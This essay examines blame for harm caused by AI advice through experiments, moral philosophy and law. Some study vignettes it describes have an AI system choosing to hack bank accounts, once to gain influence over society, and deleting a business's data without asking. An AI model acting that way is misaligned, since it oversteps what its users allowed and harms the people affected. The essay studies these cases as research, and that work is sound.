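If a chatbot advised the false expense claim, the company that made it may also be at fault, because the company trained it and decided how readily it would agree with users. Experiments on how people divide blame among user, machine and maker seem to contradict each other. In some, people hold the user less responsible when an AI system is involved, while in others they hold the user more responsible.

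### The path model of blame

The path model, part of Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe's theory of blame, describes how people judge blame. People first ask whether someone caused the harm, and then whether that person did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, blame depends on the person's reasons, and a good enough reason is a justification. If it was unintentional, blame depends on whether the person was obliged and able to prevent the harm.

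An employee who knew that the friend wasn't a client made the false claim intentionally, so they can defend it only by giving their reasons, and "the chatbot told me to" is a poor reason. The chatbot's maker did not intend the claim, but it arguably had an obligation to test how the chatbot answers such questions, and it could have changed the answers. The model of blame therefore predicts that the maker will get some blame too.

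It is harder to decide how much blame the chatbot deserves. Its advice helped cause the claim, but people may disagree about whether it intended anything. Those who think it didn't will ask whether it should have checked the company's policy. Some will reply that only people and companies have obligations, and will consider whether the maker is to blame instead.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested the model with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors in imagined cases of accidental harm involving AI. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's causal role, obligations and capacities, then divided 100% of the fault. The researchers compared pairs of parties that had both accidentally helped cause the harm. If one party had more of the two remaining factors (an obligation and a capacity to prevent the harm), it received at least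 as much fault as the other in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers received shares within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance. The model therefore ranks parties fairly well but predicts poorly how much blame each will get.

### Less responsibility with an AI assistant, or more?

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to read about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. The assistant gave advice either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the results did not differ between the two. It was active in some stories and inactive in others. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant separately, from −100 (completely disagree that they were responsible) to 100 (completely agree).

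Participants rated the driver's responsibility for a crash 28 points lower, and the assistant's 47 points higher, if the assistant had been active. When the driver avoided the crash, an active assistant was associated with a rating 43 points lower for the driver and 137 points higher for the assistant. Participants still mostly described the assistant as a tool, although people don't usually hold tools responsible.

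To test whether any warning device would have the same effect, Longin and colleagues gave 194 other people the crash story without any mention of AI. The device's rating did not rise when it was active, and seems to have fallen slightly. The driver's rating fell by 17 points, but this drop was not statistically significant in the researchers' main model. They conclude that people share responsibility with a device only if it uses AI. The device's ratings support this conclusion, but the driver's are less convincing because the difference between the 28-point drop with AI and the 17-point drop without it could easily be due to chance.

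Nyilasy and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In four studies with 1,801 people in total, participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or approving loans that clients couldn't afford. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system, and nothing in the story suggested which of the two was at fault. On a slider between the two members, participants gave the person 7 to 13 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI system. This happened whether they imagined being that person or read about someone else, and whether the mistake was serious or a mere filing error. (The paper prints one average as both 64.59 and 65.59, and the larger figure would make the top of the range 14 points. The overall effect it reports fits the smaller one.)

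The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared an active AI assistant with an inactive one, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Suppose people would rate someone's responsibility at 90 if they acted alone, 75 if they worked with an AI system and 65 if they worked with a colleague. The rating with the AI system is then 15 points lower than for acting alone, but 10 points higher than for working with a colleague.

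In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment in Jena, people felt less responsible when they shared a decision than when they decided alone, as in the driving study. They felt about as responsible when they shared it with a computer as with another person, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues found that people felt more responsible with an AI partner.

The slider may explain part of this difference, because the human's share also rises if participants simply hold an AI system less responsible than a colleague. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence of this. Participants read about fatal accidents in which two drivers, each a person or a machine, shared control of a car. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more. They also blamed a machine less when it shared the car with a human than when a machine filled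 both roles, although the car behaved identically. Almost 5,000 people took part, according to *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

The slider averages also don't show how much people disagreed. In the study of serious mistakes, answers were about twice as spread out with an AI partner as with a human one (standard deviations of 23 and 11 points). Apparently, most people split responsibility fairly evenly between two human colleagues but disagreed widely about how to split it between a person and an AI.

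The choice of comparison doesn't explain everything, because people who use AI are not always blamed less than people who work without help. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked people about Robin, who writes a blog post with or without a large language model, skims it and publishes it. The post turns out to be full of harmful disinformation. American and Chinese participants blamed Robin about equally in both cases, but British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, when Robin had used AI.

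The path model may explain why Robin's blame didn't fall. Anyone who publishes a post is obliged to read it properly, and using AI to write it doesn't make that harder. An active driving assistant, by contrast, takes over some of the work of noticing danger. An employee who copies a chatbot's description of the dinner onto the form is more like Robin, since they could easily have checked whether it was true.

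| Study | What the AI case was compared with | Measure | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues | An inactive assistant | Separate ratings, −100 to 100 | 28 points less responsible after a crash |
| Kirchkamp and Strobel | Deciding alone or with a person | Own felt responsibility, 0 to 100 | 12 to 16 points less responsible than alone, and about the same as with a person |
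| Earp and colleagues | Writing without AI | Blame, 0 to 100 | No clear change in the US or China, 11 to 13 points more blame in the UK |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | A human partner | Split scale, 0 to 100 | 7 to 13 points more responsible |
| Awad and colleagues | The machine driver in the same car | Blame for each driver | More blame than the machine when both made mistakes |

Using AI seems to reduce people's credit for good outcomes more than their blame for bad ones. When Robin's post was useful, participants in the UK, the US and China gave Robin 12 to 25 points less credit for using a standard language model than for writing without one. In the driving study, participants attributed far more responsibility to an active assistant when the driver avoided a crash than when the car crashed. An employee whose chatbot finds a legitimate refund may therefore get little credit, but still take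 most of the blame if the chatbot next suggests a false claim.

### Is it the machine's autonomy or its mind?

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see an AI system as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. An AI system works within limits that others have set. In their second study, participants rated which team member was more autonomous, and they rated the human as more autonomous by a margin about 18 points larger when the partner was an AI system. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 extra points of responsibility, or 44%.

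A rival explanation is mind perception, or how far people see a machine as able to think, intend or feel. Researchers often divide it into agency, such as planning and self-control, and experience, such as pain and pleasure. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes earlier work in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants rated the AI partner as having less of a mind than a colleague (3.6 against 4.6 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale), but this explained none of the difference in responsibility. Another study found no evidence that people took on more responsibility because AI threatened their self-worth.

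This comparison is not entirely fair to mind perception, because participants rated autonomy on the same kind of slider as responsibility, with the same two parties at the ends, but rated the partner's mind on an ordinary scale. Someone who favours one end of a slider may do so again on the next, which would make autonomy look more important than it is. The researchers also measured autonomy without varying it, so people may have held the human responsible first and then inferred that the human had been free to choose. The studies were not preregistered, and all concerned bank loans.

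Carro and Lagnado's stories about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts are a better test because they varied how much the system decided for itself. When the user ordered the hack, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user's at 50 and the AI's at 74. The ratings were almost the same when the AI also chose the goal, in a story where it wanted more influence over society. Blame seems to depend on whether the AI chose the wrongful act, but not on how much else it decided.

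Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The table shows the average blame for each role.

| Role in the story | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to hack | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Asks the other only to make money | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack when asked to make money | 94 | 74 |

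In every role, people blamed a human 20 to 40 points more than an AI system. The case closest to following bad advice was when an AI told a person to hack and the person did it. People gave that person 87 points of blame, the same as a person who ordered an AI to hack. An AI's instruction is therefore not much of an excuse, although no version tested had the person come up with the idea alone.

The results also suggest that a vague instruction can protect the person who gives it from blame. An employee who types "maximise my refund" resembles the user who asked only for money and received 50 points of blame. But that user's request was innocent, and a finance department might suspect that the employee's request was not.

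By contrast, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found no general tendency to judge humans more harshly. Their three studies, with 628 people, used stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines to a similar extent. These results may differ from Carro and Lagnado's because neither party instructed the other, so the machine did not look like a subordinate.

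In the third of these studies, blaming one party more meant blaming the other less. But in the surveys about a judge who followed an algorithm, people blamed the algorithm without blaming the judge any less. One difference is that the judge made the final decision after getting the algorithm's advice, while the humans and machines in Meier and colleagues' study acted on their own.

### Blaming the machine for one's own wrongs

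People may be quicker to see a machine as responsible when doing so benefits them. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) tested this in three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had $10 to share with a stranger. An AI adviser called Delphi judged an $8/$2 split either ethical or unethical, and the person then kept $8. Delphi did give both answers, depending on details such as whether the question began with a capital letter. Participants rated the choice from −50 to 50, where lower numbers mean more blame.

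| Delphi's view of keeping $8 | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People judged themselves more leniently than they judged Riley with Delphi's approval, and more harshly without it. Dong and Bocian conclude that people transfer responsibility to AI for their own wrongs but not for other people's. An employee might then think "the chatbot said it was fine" is a good excuse for their own claim but a poor one for a colleague's.

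However, participants in this study never rated how responsible Delphi was. The researchers assumed that Delphi's approval would make the system easier to blame. In another study, about a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian, they used a substitute for ratings of responsibility, asking how well people thought the car could do things such as sense its surroundings. People rated the car slightly higher when they imagined owning it (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale), and judged themselves 3.4 points more leniently than another owner. The statistical test treated several answers from each person as if they came from different people. A rough calculation that counts each person once puts the difference in leniency just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

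It is also odd that participants judged Riley more harshly for acting on Delphi's approval than for ignoring its disapproval. In the experiment by Leib and colleagues, observers punished people less for selfishness if an AI system had advised it. Those punishments were real, while the stories about Delphi were imaginary, but it isn't obvious why this difference would reverse the effect.

Nobody in Dong and Bocian's studies had a human adviser, so the studies can't show that AI is especially useful for excusing oneself. The fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues included both AI and human partners, and participants imagined either themselves or someone called Jo in the lending team. They gave themselves about 8 points less responsibility than Jo with an AI partner and about 10 points less with a human one, so they favoured themselves to much the same extent with either. They could still accept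 more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human.

A third study by Dong and Bocian suggests that people are similarly lenient towards members of their own group. Participants read about a man or a woman who kept $8. If Delphi had approved, they judged someone of their own gender about 7 points more leniently than someone of the other gender. Without Delphi, the two judgments hardly differed. A manager might likewise accept "the chatbot told me" as an excuse more readily from an employee they identify with.

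### Does blaming the machine shield its maker?

A company could benefit if customers blamed its chatbot instead of the company, especially if the company had given the chatbot a name and a personality. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether blame shifts this way, using stories based on real incidents, such as one in which an algorithm gave hospital administrators priority over front-line doctors for COVID-19 vaccines.

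In the first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave the AI 8%, its programmers 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. Participants also rated how much of a mind the AI had on a seven-point scale. Each extra point was associated with about 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company. This correlation doesn't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused people to divide responsibility differently.

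Joo therefore ran two experiments in which some participants read about an AI with human characteristics. In one, the AI was Tay, a tall 30-year-old who had a dog and enjoyed hiking. In the other, it was Tony, who liked to play the guitar.

| Experiment | How people assigned responsibility | AI, ordinary → human-like | Company, with ordinary → human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Separate ratings, 1 to 7 | 2.36 → 3.03 | 5.63 → 6.04 |
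| Tony | Shares of 100% | 5.8% → 10.2% | 29.5% → 23.2% |

People blamed the human-like AI more in both experiments, but they blamed the company less only when the shares had to add up to 100%. With separate ratings, they blamed the company slightly more, though this could be due to chance. The result with Tony is therefore poor evidence that people thought better of the company. It is also statistically weak, since both changes are significant only on a one-sided test and there were just 101 participants.

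In all three studies, people blamed the company much more than the AI. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car was driving itself than when a human was driving.

Mentioning the maker may reduce blame for the user more than for the AI system. Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their hacking stories who had either ignored worrying safety test results or never run any tests. Participants gave the developer a large causal role in both cases. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell, most clearly when the user had asked only for money. In that version the user had also left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse.

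This may have little to do with developers in particular. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Blame on a user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing and no other person was involved. Each part still received at least 70 points. An employee could therefore reduce their own blame by describing the expenses software in more detail. Blame did not fall for a user who had ordered the hack.

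### Where a machine's share of the fault goes

An AI system is not a legal person in the United States, so it can't be a defendant or compensate anyone. Someone else must bear any fault that jurors would have liked to assign to it. Nguyen and colleagues designed their experiment to find out who bears that fault.

Each of the 199 mock jurors judged two of four cases:

- A scammer clones a woman's voice from her online videos and fakes her kidnapping.
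- A man with kidney problems follows an AI diet plan that a friend gave him.
- An AI system leaks an author's manuscript after an editor has fed it in.
- An AI system deletes a business's data from a server with no backups.

The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer. The deployer is the company that offers the system to the public, which is not always the company that trained the underlying model.

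About 36% of jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. They did so more often in the manuscript and deleted-data cases (40% and 37% of answers), where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, than in the kidnapping and diet cases (16% and 10%), where it had not. Some jurors treated the AI as fairly independent, including one who gave it 65% of the fault because it had deleted data without asking. Another juror gave it a smaller share because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". The answer form listed the AI system as an option, which may have led some people to blame it who otherwise would not have considered it.

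Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI system in the story. The correlations with blame were 0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience, and both could be due to chance. This differs from Joo's results, perhaps because Joo asked about the mind of the system that had caused the harm.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that the AI system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. These are the answers of three jurors who had first divided the fault in the same way in the manuscript case.

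| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, much as an employer is legally liable for an employee's mistakes. Juror B scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. Juror C more than doubled the victim's share and lowered the deployer's, even though the only new information was that the AI couldn't be blamed.

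Jurors had blamed the AI system in 97 answers. In 71 of these (73%), some of the AI system's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. That part went to the user alone in 31 answers, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage".

The 73% figure includes juror B's answer as leakage, which is reasonable only if the deployer ought to take all of the machine's fault. American courts usually divide the share of someone who can't pay among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. By that standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%), again to the user slightly more often than to the victim. Blaming the AI system can therefore leave a user with more of the blame if the law later removes the system from the case.

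Even the 27% may overstate the effect of removing the AI system. People seldom give exactly the same numbers twice, so some of the apparent leakage could be ordinary inconsistency. No group divided the fault a second time with the AI system still available, which would have shown how much. The count also does not subtract answers that gave the deployer more than its proportional share.

These shifts matter because fault determines who pays. A victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence. A common compromise bars victims who are at least 50% at fault from recovering anything. When there are several defendants, proportionate liability makes each pay only for its own share of the fault, while joint and several liability lets the victim recover everything they are owed from any defendant who is even slightly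 at fault. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that jurors who knew about such thresholds would adjust their findings to help the victim. In the last part of the experiment, they explained the rules to the jurors and let them see how each division of fault would affect the payments. Some jurors learned a rule with a threshold, while others learned only rules without one. Only 10 of the 258 answers under a threshold rule crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect on its own, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

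The few jurors who moved a fault percentage across a threshold and explained themselves did not mention the money. One lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% by assuming that the deployer had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. Real jurors deliberate together, and others might have challenged such an assumption.

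Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. If a jury assigned too much of the machine's fault to a user who couldn't pay, the victim could recover the user's share from the company, as long as the company was also partly at fault. The proposal would not help when the fault is shifted to the victim, as happened in the 23 answers where only the victim took on more fault. A man who followed a chatbot's diet plan would still lose part of his compensation, or all of it in a state with contributory negligence.

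## When reliance on advice is a valid excuse, in ethics and in law

Observers often blame people less for following bad advice, but they may be wrong to do so. In the experiments with eager-to-please advisers, they were lenient even though everyone knew the adviser had a reason to approve. To judge whether advice is a good excuse, it helps to write out the argument that the advised person is making. For the employee with the £60 dinner, it might go like this:

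1. I didn't know that the claim broke the rules.
2. The adviser seemed competent to tell me.
3. I told the adviser the relevant facts.
4. I had no good reason to doubt the answer.
5. So I am not to blame for the claim, or I am less to blame.

Nothing in this argument requires a human adviser. It doesn't require an adviser who is at fault either, since competent advisers make honest mistakes.

### Testing the excuse

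Suppose a doctor tells a patient that a new medicine is safe to take before driving. The patient takes it, falls asleep at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The patient did not know about the risk, had good reason to trust the doctor, and could hardly have checked the answer against the medical literature. This looks like a complete excuse. The patient would lose it if they had kept quiet about the sleeping tablets they also take, or had felt drowsy after taking the same medicine the day before.

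The employee's argument usually fails because they know the dinner was with a friend and, if they have read the policy, that it covers only meals with clients. The argument is stronger if the policy is unclear, for example if it doesn't define "client" and the friend asked about the company's prices over dinner. In that case it matters who gave the advice. A colleague who has worked there for ten years probably knows how the finance department reads the rule. A general chatbot may never have seen the policy, so unless the employee pastes it in, the answer is a guess about what companies usually allow. And if the employee asks about dinner with "a business contact" without mentioning that the contact is a friend, a "yes" doesn't apply to their case.

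The excuse is weakest for a user who keeps prompting a chatbot until it agrees, because every refusal is a reason to doubt the eventual yes. Suppose a chatbot approves 80% of acceptable claims and 20% of unacceptable ones, its answers are independent, and the user starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. After a single yes, the claim is 80% likely to be acceptable. After four refusals and then a yes, it is less than 2% likely to be. Real answers from one chatbot are not independent, so each answer, including the yes, would count for less than in this example.

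People can have good reasons to ask for advice twice. A patient, for example, may see a second doctor because the first barely listened. Asking again is suspicious when the person keeps only the answer they wanted instead of weighing them all.

### Ignorance that is the person's own fault

Even real ignorance may not excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor did not know of the danger, but he should have read about it in a recent medical journal. Smith asks whether he is to blame for the injury or only for failing to read the journal.

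An employee who makes a false claim after asking a chatbot instead of reading the policy raises the same question. If blame carries forward from the failure to read the policy, the employee is to blame for the false claim. If it doesn't, they are to blame only for not spending five minutes reading, which is a small fault however much the company loses. The motive for staying ignorant also seems to matter. An employee who forgot the policy existed is careless, while one who avoided it in order not to know is looking for an excuse, or "moral wiggle room."

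### Advice about right and wrong

So far the advice has been about facts, including what the rules say. But the employee may know that the policy forbids the claim and ask whether it would be all right to make it anyway. When one person tells another what is right or wrong, philosophers call it moral testimony. Many of them think there is something regrettable about relying on it, even when it is correct.

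Wiland, in *Moral advice and joint agency*, explains why with an imagined adviser called Sophie, who is as trustworthy on moral questions as anyone could be. Someone who follows Sophie's advice may know what to do without understanding why. They also do the right thing without acting on the reasons that make it right, so their act seems to have less moral worth. Similarly, Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only to protect the shop's reputation, deserves less credit than one who does so because it is right.

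These objections concern credit for right acts, and it isn't obvious what they imply about blame for wrong ones. Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) that moral ignorance excuses people just as factual ignorance does, if they are not to blame for it. Elizabeth Harman disagrees in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She thinks people can be blameworthy for a false moral belief even if they formed it carefully, so the belief often doesn't excuse acting on it. An employee whom a trusted mentor sincerely convinced that padding expenses is fair might be blameless on Rosen's view, but on Harman's they could be to blame for both the belief and the padding.

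For ordinary expense claims, the dispute may not matter much, because few adults need an adviser to tell them that lying for money is wrong. In the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, advice to lie did not convince people on average that over-reporting was justifiable. The dispute matters more where thoughtful people disagree. A family deciding whether to end a relative's treatment can reasonably rely on the doctor about the chance of recovery. The doctor has no similar expertise on whether a few more months in pain would be worth living, so "the doctor told us to" excuses a mistake about the prognosis better than a mistake about the value of those months.

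Wiland answers the worry about moral worth by arguing that an adviser and the person who takes the advice can act together, much as a conductor who makes no sound is still part of an orchestra's performance. The adviser has the right reason and the other person does the right act, so together they do the right thing for the right reason. He limits this to cases where the person acts soon and the adviser stays around to help. He leaves aside cases like that of a grandfather whose advice about retirement still influences someone decades after his death.

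If people can share credit in this way, they can presumably share blame too, which would make a colleague who says "claim it" a party to the false claim. That doesn't obviously reduce the employee's blame, since both can be fully to blame. A chatbot is always available for further guidance, so it satisfies Wiland's practical limits better than most colleagues do, but it is much less clear that a chatbot can act together with anyone.

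### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that blaming an adviser does not by itself reduce the follower's blame, although the phrase "sharing the blame" suggests that it does. In his view, a person's responsibility depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could control, not on how many other people were responsible.

Blame does not seem to be a fixed sum that wrongdoers divide between them. Suppose two employees, unaware of each other, each send a thief the password to the company's bank account, and either message would have been enough. It is hard to believe that each deserves only half as much blame as a lone culprit because someone else did the same thing.

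Advice can lower the follower's blame by giving them good grounds for a false belief. For example, an employee whose manager lied about a policy is less to blame for breaking it. A chatbot's advice can excuse someone in the same way, whether or not a machine can be blamed, much as black ice excuses a careful driver.

The case is harder when two contributions are both necessary, as when two people push a car that neither could move alone. Some philosophers think each is less responsible than a person who moved it single-handed, because each did only part of the causing. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, however, needing both people doesn't lower either one's responsibility score. Even on the first view, a gust of wind in place of the second person would lower the first person's responsibility just as much.

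People who aren't philosophers sometimes seem to shift blame. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, by Kneer and Stuart, reports an experiment with 347 Americans. Participants blamed a farming company somewhat less for a risky fertiliser when its robot was more sophisticated, although the difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

In English criminal law, an adviser's guilt does not reduce the guilt of the person who follows the advice. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, quotes an 1861 statute under which anyone who counsels an indictable offence can be punished "as a principal offender". Compensation works differently, because the victim can recover the loss only once.

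### Responsibility gaps

If a person has a good excuse for following a machine's advice, perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm the advice causes. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

The best-known argument for such gaps is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control. With ordinary products, the instructions determine who has control. The owner of a candle is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because no owner could have expected that.

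Machines that learn upset this arrangement because their behaviour changes after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. He also imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The owners did not order this behaviour, and the makers could not have predicted it. The makers also could not have removed the errors beforehand, because such machines learn by trial and error. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either the owners or the makers responsible, and that society won't give these machines up.

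Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when responsibility gaps would arise, without denying that they could. If an engineer sends out an unpredictable vehicle without trying to identify the risks and it injures bystanders, she is to blame despite the unpredictability, because she failed to take reasonable care. She is even more clearly to blame if she knew the risk was high or wanted the harm. A gap could therefore arise only if everyone had been careful and the machine's autonomy was what removed the blame. Königs thinks believers in gaps have not described such a case. He also argues that gaps would not be very worrying if they did occur.

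Matthias can answer part of this. In his lift example, errors were inevitable even if the manufacturer was careful. But he also allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers, which narrows the responsibility gap considerably. He points out that society already accepts some losses for which nobody is to blame, such as when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The errors of a carefully made lift may be closer to those losses than to a new moral problem.

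Another reply, proposed in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), is to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

Advice is less likely to create a responsibility gap than Matthias's machines are, because a person decides what to do with it. The employee's expense claim would leave such a gap only if the employee had a full excuse and the chatbot's maker had taken proper care, for instance by testing how it answers questions about expenses. The sleepy driver's case comes closer, because there might be nobody to blame for the crash if a well-tested medical chatbot, instead of a doctor, had given the assurance about the medicine. The cyclist would still need compensation, but insurance can provide that without anyone being at fault.

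### Moral crumple zones

The opposite worry is that people will find someone to blame whether or not that person deserves it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

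Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, and that managers had put up with clogged pipes for weeks.

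Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an article on the same research, calls Air France Flight 447 the clearest example. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors during a storm over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots misread the situation and stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Pilots who mostly supervise a computer get little practice at flying by hand, and this crew had to take over without warning when the instruments were least reliable.

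MIT Technology Review compares this crash with one in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle. The safety driver, the only one convicted, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber. This is a less clear example of a moral crumple zone, because the driver had some control and failed to use it. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety practices, so she was not the only one at fault.

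Elish chose these three cases because they illustrate the idea well, so they can't show how common crumple zones are. Responsibility gaps and crumple zones can also occur together. When nobody deserves much blame, people may still blame the nearest person, as when mock jurors moved an AI system's share of the fault onto its user.

The employee with the £60 dinner is not a moral crumple zone, because they had full control over the claim. A better example would be a clerk who must approve 300 claims a day with an AI tool and is told to check every recommendation. In an eight-hour day, that allows 96 seconds per claim, so the clerk would seldom have time to exercise the control that their signature implies.

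### Relying on a lawyer's advice

The conditions for this excuse in American federal law closely match the employee's argument. A defendant accused of a crime that requires an intention to break the law can point to a lawyer's advice. Courts generally require that the defendant sought the advice in good faith before acting, thought the lawyer competent, disclosed all the important facts and then followed the advice. Meeting these conditions helps to show that the defendant didn't mean to break the law, but it is no defence to a strict liability offence.

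The US Tax Court applies a similar test when taxpayers try to avoid a penalty for an incorrect return. In *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), it asked whether the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise, whether the taxpayer supplied accurate and necessary information, and whether the taxpayer relied on the advice in good faith. The doctors in that case lost, partly because they had relied on people selling them the insurance scheme. The law is stricter here than the observers who forgave people whose advisers were eager to please.

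Reliance on advice is not a valid excuse when the matter is simple enough to understand without an expert. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor filed an estate tax return late because his lawyer had missed the deadline. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty. It said that taxpayers can rely on an expert about difficult questions of law, because requiring a second opinion would defeat the purpose of asking. But it also said that nobody needs to be an expert to know that tax returns have deadlines. By the same reasoning, an employee doesn't need an expert to know that an old friend isn't a client.

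Even an accurate chatbot would probably fail the Tax Court's first condition, because it is not a professional. Federal tax regulations also define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer", and American law does not treat an AI system as a person. A taxpayer might argue that the company behind the chatbot is legally a person and that the chatbot's output is the company's analysis. That argument is harder to make if the company tells users in its terms not to treat the output as professional advice.

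The other conditions are easier to meet. A saved conversation could prove exactly which facts the user disclosed, but it could also show that they rephrased the question repeatedly until they got the answer they wanted.

Chatbot advice might help a criminal defendant even if it doesn't qualify for the formal defence. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of tax law can show that a defendant did not wilfully break it, even if the misunderstanding was unreasonable. Someone who sincerely but unreasonably believed a chatbot could therefore avoid conviction for a wilful tax crime but still owe the tax and a civil penalty.

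### A company that disowned its chatbot

It matters whose chatbot gave the advice. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website, which said the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay.

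In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim it called "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another.

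The tribunal had to decide whether Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, which is also the main question in the employee's argument. Unlike the employee, Moffatt had done nothing wrong, so he was not offering an excuse. The tribunal's answer still suggests that an employee who asks the company's own expenses chatbot has a much stronger argument than one who asks a general chatbot, because the company chose that adviser and would have little reason to object when staff believed it. The employee would still need to have described the dinner honestly. *Moffatt* is a ruling by a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts, even in Canada.

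### Lawyers who relied on AI

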